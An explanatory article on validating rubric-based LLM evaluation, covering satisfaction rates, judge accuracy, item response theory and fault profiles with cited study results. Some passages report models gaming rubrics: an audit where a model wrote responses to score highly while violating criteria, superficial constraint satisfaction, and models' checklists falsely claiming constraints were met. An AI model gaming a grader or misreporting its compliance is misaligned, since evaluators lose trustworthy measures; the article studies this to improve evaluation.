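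Sharma and colleagues took the constraints that the first article had met and made them harder. GPT-5 Mini's satisfaction rate on news then fell from 95.1% to 78.2%. If a methodological standard requires easy constraints, an evaluator can keep them and report a baseline, which is the score a text gets when its author sees the task but not the rubric. A score of 60% is a much smaller gain over a baseline of 55% than over one of 10%.

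Texts can also meet a constraint only superficially. A model asked for a story with a happy ending might just add a sentence stating that the ending is happy. To detect this, Sharma and colleagues had a model shorten each article to a quarter of its length and checked the constraints again. On news articles with specific constraints, GPT-5 Mini's satisfaction rate fell from 78.8% to 29.3%.

Much of that fall comes from the shorter length, since GPT-5 Mini met only 37.1% of the constraints when it wrote articles of about that length from the start. Llama-3 8B's articles met 6.5% of the constraints after shortening, compared with 21.2% for articles it wrote short from the start, which is stronger evidence that it had met many constraints superficially. This test suits stories better than protocols, because a good summary of a protocol could easily leave out details that matter, such as the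 opaque envelopes.

### Verdicts, averages and targets

The judge's accuracy is the easiest premise to check, because people can grade a sample of the same constraints. The best judges come close to human annotators' accuracy on clear constraints, but a judge with good average accuracy can still get a particular constraint wrong nearly every time.

The usual objection to the average is that success on a minor constraint can make up for failure on a vital one, though gates and weights can limit this. Sadler adds that polished presentation shouldn't earn any credit when a piece of work barely addresses the task. But Sadler also cites research in which formulas for combining evidence sometimes matched or beat expert judges, and equal or even random weights sometimes worked nearly as well as carefully calculated ones. In other settings, experts consistently did better than formulas.

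The formulas could be tested that way because there was an outcome to check them against, such as a later economic result or a laboratory test. Sadler points out that a student's essay has no such outcome, but some other texts do. A researcher could check whether the protocols that scored well led to trials that recruited enough patients and finished, although funding and luck would also affect the result.

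Evidence that a score tracks quality among ordinary texts doesn't show that it does so among texts written to raise the score. In medicine, training a model on a rubric raised its score while its answers became less appropriate. In research planning, experts preferred the trained model's plans overall but found them less feasible. In terms of the formula above, training can lower *r* because the model improves what the rubric lists at the expense of what the rubric omits.

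### Comparing scores with experts' marks

*Criterion validity* is the extent to which a score agrees with a trusted outside measure. The "criterion" in this term is the outside measure, not a constraint. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of grading with experts' marks:

- The judge gives one grade, using the whole rubric in a single call.
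- A language model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- The judge answers yes or no for each item in a separate call, and a program adds up the results.
- A language model splits the rubric into broad criteria and weighted sub-criteria.
- Software searches for a prompt that reduces grading errors on artificial examples.

Adding up yes/no items is the closest to a satisfaction rate. The test used five judges, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and four sets of texts. The essays came from school students, the biology answers from a language model, and the DNA-ordering records from AI agents using a supplier's software. The fourth set contained chatbot replies to harmful requests. Dev and colleagues measured the average distance from the experts' mark as a fraction of the scale, so 0.10 means a tenth of the scale. Averaged over the five judges, the errors were:

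| Texts | How the judge split the grade | Error with one grade | Error with a split grade | Judges that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | Weighted sub-criteria | 0.129 | 0.156 | 0 of 5 |
| Replies to harmful requests | Weighted sub-criteria | 0.119 | 0.257 | 0 of 5 |
| Biology answers | Yes/no items | 0.168 | 0.146 | 3 of 5 |
| DNA-ordering records | Yes/no items | 0.058 | 0.092 | 0 of 5 |

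Rewriting the rubric or searching for a better prompt didn't reliably reduce grading error either, and sometimes increased it greatly. When GPT-4.1 graded the replies to harmful requests, its error was 0.10 with the original rubric, 0.44 with the rewritten one and 0.47 with the optimised prompt.

These results are a reason not to assume that splitting a grade into sub-criteria brings it closer to an expert's judgement. They are weaker evidence against constraints written by experts, because a language model wrote the sub-criteria for both the essays and the harmful requests. The experts also graded each essay as a whole, which favoured a judge that did the same. For the harmful requests, people mainly decided whether the chatbot did what the user asked, and splitting that simple question into several can easily obscure the answer.

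The biology answers are the fairest test of yes/no items, because each question had its own list of 1 to 22 requirements. Checking each requirement in a separate call helped the three smaller judges and slightly hurt GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. But the single-grade method also used the experts' scoring guide, so the comparison is more about how to check a list than whether to use one. There were only 48 answers, and most of the differences could be due to chance. Dev and colleagues left out reasoning models, so newer judges may give different results. A developer should compare a satisfaction rate with a single overall grade before assuming that the extra work improves accuracy.

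### Agreement between judges and resistance to gaming

Developers often report agreement between judges because it requires no expert marks. *PReMISE* shows why agreement alone isn't enough. It audited rubrics from six automatic methods. Each rubric is a reusable set of criteria for judging answers to many prompts. Three LLM judges scored ordinary responses, and the audit measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

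The audit then tested whether a judge could be fooled. For each criterion, one model wrote responses that were meant to score highly while violating the criterion's purpose. The judge scored them from 0 to 10. A checker model, which couldn't see the score or the strategy, decided whether each high-scoring response was an exploit. An attempt succeeded if the response scored at least 7 and the checker called it an exploit.

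| Source of the rubric | Agreement between judges | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 52% |
| PReMISE, before repairs | 0.53 | 46% |
| AutoRule | 0.51 | 50% |
| CritiQ | 0.36 | 44% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 30% |

AgentEval and Inverse CAI had almost the same agreement, but Inverse CAI was much easier to exploit. Auto-Rubric had the lowest agreement and was the hardest to exploit, but it isn't necessarily the best rubric, because on one dataset its criteria applied to only 3% of prompts on average. Inverse CAI's exploitability also wasn't apparent from how accurately it predicted which response people preferred. Accuracy ranged only from 65.0% to 68.7% across the rubrics, and Inverse CAI was near the middle at 67.5%.

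The exact rates are uncertain because the checker was also a language model. When three people reviewed its decisions, a majority of them confirmed 72.7% of the exploits it had identified. If that proportion held for every rubric, the rate for Inverse CAI would fall from 52% to about 38%, which is still high. A more capable attacker might find more exploits. The criteria were broader than well-written constraints, so these rates may not apply to a rubric with precise requirements and examples of near misses.

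The rewritten criteria included conditions for when they apply, descriptions of what not to reward, and score limits for responses with particular faults. These changes reduced successful attempts from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement fell only from 0.531 to 0.519. But accuracy at predicting people's preferences stayed at about 65%. A separate repair, which kept only criteria that tended to favour the preferred response, raised accuracy to 68.6% but reduced successful attempts by only about three percentage points.

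### What a developer should show

Researchers who validate examinations look for five kinds of evidence, which *What counts as validity evidence?* (2014) lists as content, response process, internal structure, relations with other variables, and consequences. A developer who wants to claim that a satisfaction rate measures quality could provide the following:

1. Content: specialists try to find excellent texts that score badly and poor texts that score well, as in Sadler's test. The developer publishes the failures they find and the baseline score of texts whose authors never saw the rubric.
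2. Response process, meaning how the judge arrives at its verdicts: the developer reports sensitivity and specificity for each important constraint, using texts like those the rubric will grade.
3. Internal structure, meaning how the constraints relate to one another: the developer identifies overlaps and shows whether the ranking changes under other reasonable weights.
4. Relations with other variables: specialists who haven't seen the rubric rank the same texts, and the developer compares their rankings with the satisfaction rate.
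5. Consequences: if people will use the score as a target, specialists compare texts from before and after the optimisation, and someone tries to exploit the rubric.

The comparison with specialists' rankings is the most direct test of a claim about quality. It should include two simpler measures, a single overall grade from the same judge and the length of the text. If either predicts the specialists' rankings as well as the satisfaction rate does, the rubric isn't improving the measurement of overall quality. The developer should also report how well the specialists agree with one another, because a score can't be expected to match their rankings closely if they disagree.

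*Validation of educational assessments*, a guide for medical educators, warns against reporting evidence about a score without weighing it against the score's intended use. It also notes that performance on one clinical task often doesn't predict performance on another, so the tasks in a test should represent the whole field it is meant to cover. If language models are similarly uneven, a high score on trial protocols for blood-pressure drugs is weak evidence that a model can write a good protocol for a surgical trial.

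## What the separate verdicts show about a model

A developer who knows only that a model meets 80% of the constraints can't tell what to fix. The separate verdicts contain that information, and a *fault profile* sorts them to show where the failures occur. In this invented example, four models each wrote 20 trial protocols. The table gives the number of each model's protocols that meet each constraint.

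| Constraint | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Elm | All 80 protocols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 Primary outcome | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| C2 Sample size | 19 | 18 | 19 | 11 | 67 |
| C3 Random sequence | 11 | 19 | 19 | 12 | 61 |
| C4 Allocation concealment | 5 | 18 | 16 | 4 | 43 |
| C5 Blinding | 10 | 19 | 18 | 10 | 57 |
| C6 Eligibility | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 78 |
| C7 Primary analysis | 20 | 17 | 19 | 14 | 70 |
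| C8 Missing data | 18 | 8 | 16 | 7 | 49 |
| C9 Harms | 18 | 12 | 18 | 8 | 56 |
| C10 Data sharing | 19 | 9 | 15 | 16 | 59 |
| **Satisfaction rate** | **80%** | **80%** | **90%** | **60%** | **77.5%** |

Ash and Birch have the same average but need different fixes. Ash's protocols rarely include an explanation of allocation concealment. Birch's usually include one but often omit the plans for missing data and data sharing. Concealment is the most frequently missed constraint overall, but Birch and Cedar usually meet it, so it can be satisfied.

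Grouping the constraints by type makes the contrast clearer:

| Type of constraint | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Elm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic design (C1, C2, C6, C7) | 99% | 94% | 98% | 79% |
| Protection against bias (C3–C5) | 43% | 93% | 88% | 43% |
| Missing data, harms and data sharing (C8–C10) | 92% | 48% | 82% | 52% |

Each group combines 60 or 80 verdicts per model, so its rate is steadier than a rate based on 20 verdicts. But a group average can also hide differences. Elm's 52% in the last row combines 16 protocols that cover data sharing with only 7 that cover missing data.

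The tables don't show how the failures are distributed across protocols. Ash and Birch each have 40 failures. Suppose that every Ash protocol misses between one and three constraints, while eight Birch protocols are complete and the other twelve account for all 40 failures. If the eight complete protocols are all for drug trials and the other twelve are for trials of exercise or counselling, Birch's problem is with non-drug trials, and a general reminder about missing data might not fix it.

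### Whether a constraint separates the models

The share of texts that meet a constraint shows how easy that constraint is to meet. All 80 protocols state the primary outcome, so C1 adds the same amount to every model's score and can't help to rank the models. An evaluator may still want to keep C1 to catch regressions, such as the next version of Ash stating the primary outcome in only 15 of 20 protocols.

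The separate verdicts also show whether texts that meet one constraint tend to do well on the others. In the invented data, protocols that explain their sample size meet 7.1 of the other nine constraints on average, and those that don't meet 6.0. For data sharing the order is reversed, with 6.9 for protocols that meet it and 7.3 for those that don't. The usual summary is the *item-rest correlation*, the correlation between the verdicts on one constraint and the scores on the rest. Leaving the constraint out of the second score avoids correlating it with itself.

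A negative correlation is a reason to check the constraint, and often its answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) analysed the answers of 114 models to 20,986 multiple-choice items to find those on which stronger models were less likely to match the official answer. A language model that weighed several strong models' assessments judged the official answer wrong for 95% of the 200 most suspicious items. Ranking the items by their item-rest correlations alone did nearly as well, at 88%.

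These items had fixed answers, so the result doesn't transfer directly to rubrics. A negative correlation for C10 could mean that the judge misreads data-sharing statements or that weaker models add a stock sentence about data sharing to everything. Either way, the evaluator should read some of the verdicts before changing the constraint, rather than delete it automatically, as Rubricon's pruning rule might.

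Land and Bikel also found 1,685 items, about 8%, on which every generative model gave the same answer. Most of those answers were correct, and many of the items concerned safety. Such items don't help rank today's models, but a developer would want to know if a new model got them wrong.

### Difficulty and discrimination

*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for scoring examinations, combines both statistics in one model. In its common two-parameter form, the probability of meeting constraint *j* is

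probability = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*ⱼ(θ − *b*ⱼ)))

Here θ is the ability of the model or the quality of the text, depending on what the evaluator is measuring. The difficulty *b*ⱼ is the ability at which the probability is 50%, and the discrimination *a*ⱼ determines how steeply the probability rises with ability. When ability is one unit above the difficulty, the probability is 73% if the discrimination is 1 and 88% if it is 2. Software estimates all these values together, choosing those that best fit the verdicts.

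Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, use this formula to grade search results. An LLM judge compares the documents found for each query, which ranks them finely but gives scores that aren't comparable between queries, since the best of a bad set can score as high as the best of a good one. The judge therefore also answers the same five yes/no questions about every document. The item response model uses those answers to shift and stretch each query's scores onto a common scale. These are its estimates for the five questions:

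| Question about the document | Difficulty | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Is it on the right topic? | −2.57 | 1.17 |
| Does it contain useful information? | −2.00 | 1.05 |
| Does it discuss the particular thing asked about? | −0.25 | 0.94 |
| Does it answer the question directly? | 0.71 | 1.16 |
| Does it treat the topic in depth? | 4.12 | 0.69 |

By the formula, a document with a quality of 0.71 has a 50% chance of passing the question about a direct answer, about a 98% chance of passing the one about topic, and about a 9% chance of passing the one about depth.

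To test the scale, 46 people graded documents without seeing the scores. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade was 0.538 before the adjustment and 0.795 after it. That is a large improvement, but the five questions are naturally ordered from vaguely relevant to thorough. Ten items from SPIRIT have no such order, since explaining a sample size doesn't make a protocol more likely to cover data sharing.

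Evidence from generated text suggests that a single quality scale leaves out a lot of information. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict each verdict on a response from the other verdicts on it. The other verdicts helped only modestly. Given one response that met a constraint and one that didn't, the method gave the first a higher probability of meeting it 65.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

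Yazdani and colleagues also show that the logistic formula ranks responses to the same rubric by the sum of the discriminations of the constraints they meet, which is equivalent to ranking them by a weighted satisfaction rate. Each weight reflects how strongly a verdict indicates general quality, so a vital constraint can have a low weight. For example, if allocation concealment had little connection with the other nine constraints, it would have little influence on the ranking, however much its absence could damage a trial.

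The theory is more convincing as a way to shorten a rubric. A constraint provides the most information about ability when its outcome is uncertain:

information = *a*ⱼ² × probability × (1 − probability)

A constraint that every model meets provides no information for ranking them. In *CalibratedRubric*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the information each constraint provides to choose constraints for financial tasks that call for a recommendation. They needed 49 constraints to come close to the full ranking of 15 systems, compared with 131 chosen at random. But in five of their six datasets, standard statistical criteria favoured a simpler statistical model in which every constraint has the same discrimination. Small leaderboards contain too little data to estimate each constraint's discrimination separately. With only four models, as in the invented table, an evaluator should use simple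 counts.

### Where research agents fail

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch Bench II*, provide a real case of equal scores with different faults. Their benchmark tests agents that search the web and write long reports. It has 132 tasks and 9,430 constraints taken from articles by human experts. The constraints cover finding information, analysing it and presenting it. These are the results for three of the systems, tested in late 2025:

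| System | Information | Analysis | Presentation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 Deep Research | 39.98% | 49.85% | 89.16% | 45.40% |
| Qwen3-Max Deep Research | 34.18% | 48.04% | 74.59% | 39.25% |
| Grok Deep Search | 33.52% | 42.50% | 91.42% | 39.23% |

Qwen3-Max and Grok differ by 0.02 points overall, but Grok is 17 points ahead on presentation and Qwen3-Max is more than 5 ahead on analysis. The presentation gap barely affects the total because few constraints concern presentation. The published scores for all the systems imply that presentation has only about 6% of the weight.

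All eight systems in the study did much better on presentation than on finding information, so a well-organised report is weak evidence that the system found the important information. Scores have since risen. Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* leaderboard, which uses 130 tasks, lists a top score of 56.1%.

The profile shows where an agent fails but not always why. An agent that never found the relevant figures can't analyse them, so some failures of analysis probably result from failures of search. The constraints also contain the experts' conclusions. One constraint requires a report to attribute the loss of workers in small cities to a mismatch of jobs, so a report with a different, well-supported explanation would fail it.

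A benchmark's constraints can also be designed for diagnosis. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) derives each constraint from a link in a tree of related topics, so it can measure breadth across the main branches separately from depth along each one. The overall score is the geometric mean of the two (the square root of breadth times depth), which slightly penalises uneven performance. An agent with 80% breadth and 40% depth scores 57%, while an agent with 60% on both scores 60%. The best of 16 agents scored 57.04%.

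### Constraints that models recite and still break

Separate verdicts can also help rule out an explanation. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models 38 research briefs, each with five to eight firm constraints. Over six turns, a simulated user pressed the model to make its proposal more novel or add another component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the constraints in a separate copy of the conversation.

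The models' restatements were 97.3% accurate, but their proposals often departed from the constraints. The share of conversations with an accurate restatement and a proposal that didn't fully respect the constraints ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, and from 42.1% to 98.7% with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Forgetting therefore can't be the main cause. Reminders reduced the problem for some models but made almost no difference for Llama. In 91% of the affected conversations, the Opus judge rated a constraint as stretched, not clearly broken.

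Kruthof then sorted the constraints by type. These rates cover five commercial models and count both stretched and broken constraints:

| Type | Constraints | Not fully met, all conversations | Not fully met, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource limit | 7 | 19.8% | 25.7% |
| Limit on number or scope | 7 | 9.6% | 15.7% |
| Data source | 16 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Minimum sample | 35 | 5.3% | 6.0% |
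| Design requirement | 71 | 4.4% | 5.8% |
| Method requirement | 56 | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| Duration | 17 | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| Prohibition | 25 | 2.5% | 3.6% |

A test found no clear evidence that pressure affects some types of constraint more than others (*p* = 0.441), and the top two rows are based on only seven constraints each. It would still make sense for a request for one more component to strain a budget more than a prohibition does. Kruthof earlier stated that four types of numerical limit accounted for 82.6% of the extra failures under pressure, but withdrew that claim.

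### How 96.3% agreement can mean little

Some of these constraints contain numbers that a program can check. In 2,981 cases where the proposal stated a relevant value, the program and the LLM judge agreed 96.3% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.16.

The program and the judge agreed on 96.3% of the cases, barely more than chance would produce, because both rarely found a problem. The program flagged 0.5% of the cases and the judge 3.9%, so the agreement expected by chance is about 95.6% (0.995 × 0.961, plus a tiny share flagged by both).

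Judging by the percentages, the two flagged about 120 cases between them, but both flagged only about 11 of those. Part of the mismatch comes from stretched constraints, which a program that compares numbers can't easily recognise. When only clear violations counted as problems, kappa rose to 0.37.

The judge missed failures that human raters caught. On 486 constraints that both assessed, the raters found 61 not fully met and the judge found 26. The raters called 27 of them clear violations, while the judge called none of them that. The judge had also read each model's closing checklist, which the raters hadn't seen, and those checklists almost always listed a constraint as satisfied even when the model had departed from it. That may have influenced the judge. In any case, a table of faults by type can only include the faults that the judge notices.

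### Using failed verdicts to rewrite instructions

Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether verdicts and explanations from Autorubric could improve an agent without retraining it. Llama 3.1 8B wrote peer reviews of ten scientific papers, and a judge graded the reviews on ten constraints. A second model received the failed constraints with the judge's explanations and rewrote the agent's instructions.

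| Instructions | Score from Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|
| None | 0.17 |
| One vague line | 0.47 |
| Rewritten once from the failed verdicts | 0.85 |
| Written by an expert | 0.82 |

A single revision raised the score from 0.47 to 0.85, but the same judge supplied the feedback and graded the result. When GPT-5.4-mini graded newly generated reviews, the score rose from 0.58 to 0.74, and the expert's instructions scored 0.78. The rewritten instructions therefore seem to improve on the vague line, but the evidence doesn't show that they are better than the expert's, and they didn't eliminate factual errors.

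The new instructions were tailored to the same constraints used to grade them, so the gain may not carry over to another rubric. The main comparison also didn't include a version in which the second model saw only the total score. Knowing which constraints failed probably helped, since a score of 0.47 gives a reviser little to work with, but the experiment doesn't measure how much.

### When a profile misleads

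An apparent fault in a model's profile may be the judge's error. In the invented table, Ash might describe concealment well in words that the judge doesn't recognise. A judge can also miss a real fault, which is harder to spot because the fault doesn't appear in the profile. Rao and Callison-Burch found that, on a set of chatbot conversations, Gemini-3-Flash identified 70% of the replies that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. A developer relying on that judge would conclude that the chatbot was seldom wordy. Peng and colleagues found that judges' accuracy also varies by type of constraint, so even a difference between two groups of constraints can come from the judge. Before changing the model, the developer should read a few passes and failures for the constraint in question.

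Small samples also limit comparisons between models. Cedar meets the concealment constraint in 16 of 20 protocols, which gives a 95% interval of about 58% to 92% for its true rate. Birch meets it in 18, but that difference is too small to show that Birch is better at concealment. Ash meets it in only 5, and a gap as large as the one between Ash and Birch would almost never arise by chance.

The risk of a chance finding grows with the number of comparisons. If two models are equally good on all ten constraints, and the evaluator runs an independent test on each at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Li and colleagues compared seven research systems' results on English and Chinese tasks and found a significant difference only for Grok (*p* = 0.034). Even if language made no difference to any system, at least one of the seven tests would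 still come out significant about 30% of the time. Qwen3-Max had almost the same gap between languages as Grok, 4.6 points against 4.9, which is another reason not to single out Grok.

The *Holm correction* reduces this risk. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold. Kruthof applied it when testing whether pressure raised the share of constraints that each model didn't fully meet. The rise was significant for six of the seven models before the correction, but for only two after it. A developer who is looking for possible faults to investigate can be less strict, as long as they confirm a fault on new texts before reporting it.

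The judge's stated reason may also be a rationalisation, so a developer should test it before rewriting the instructions. If the stated reason for failing a protocol on C4 is that the envelopes aren't described as opaque, adding "opaque" to the protocol should change the verdict. If it doesn't, instructions based on that reason would probably fix the wrong thing.
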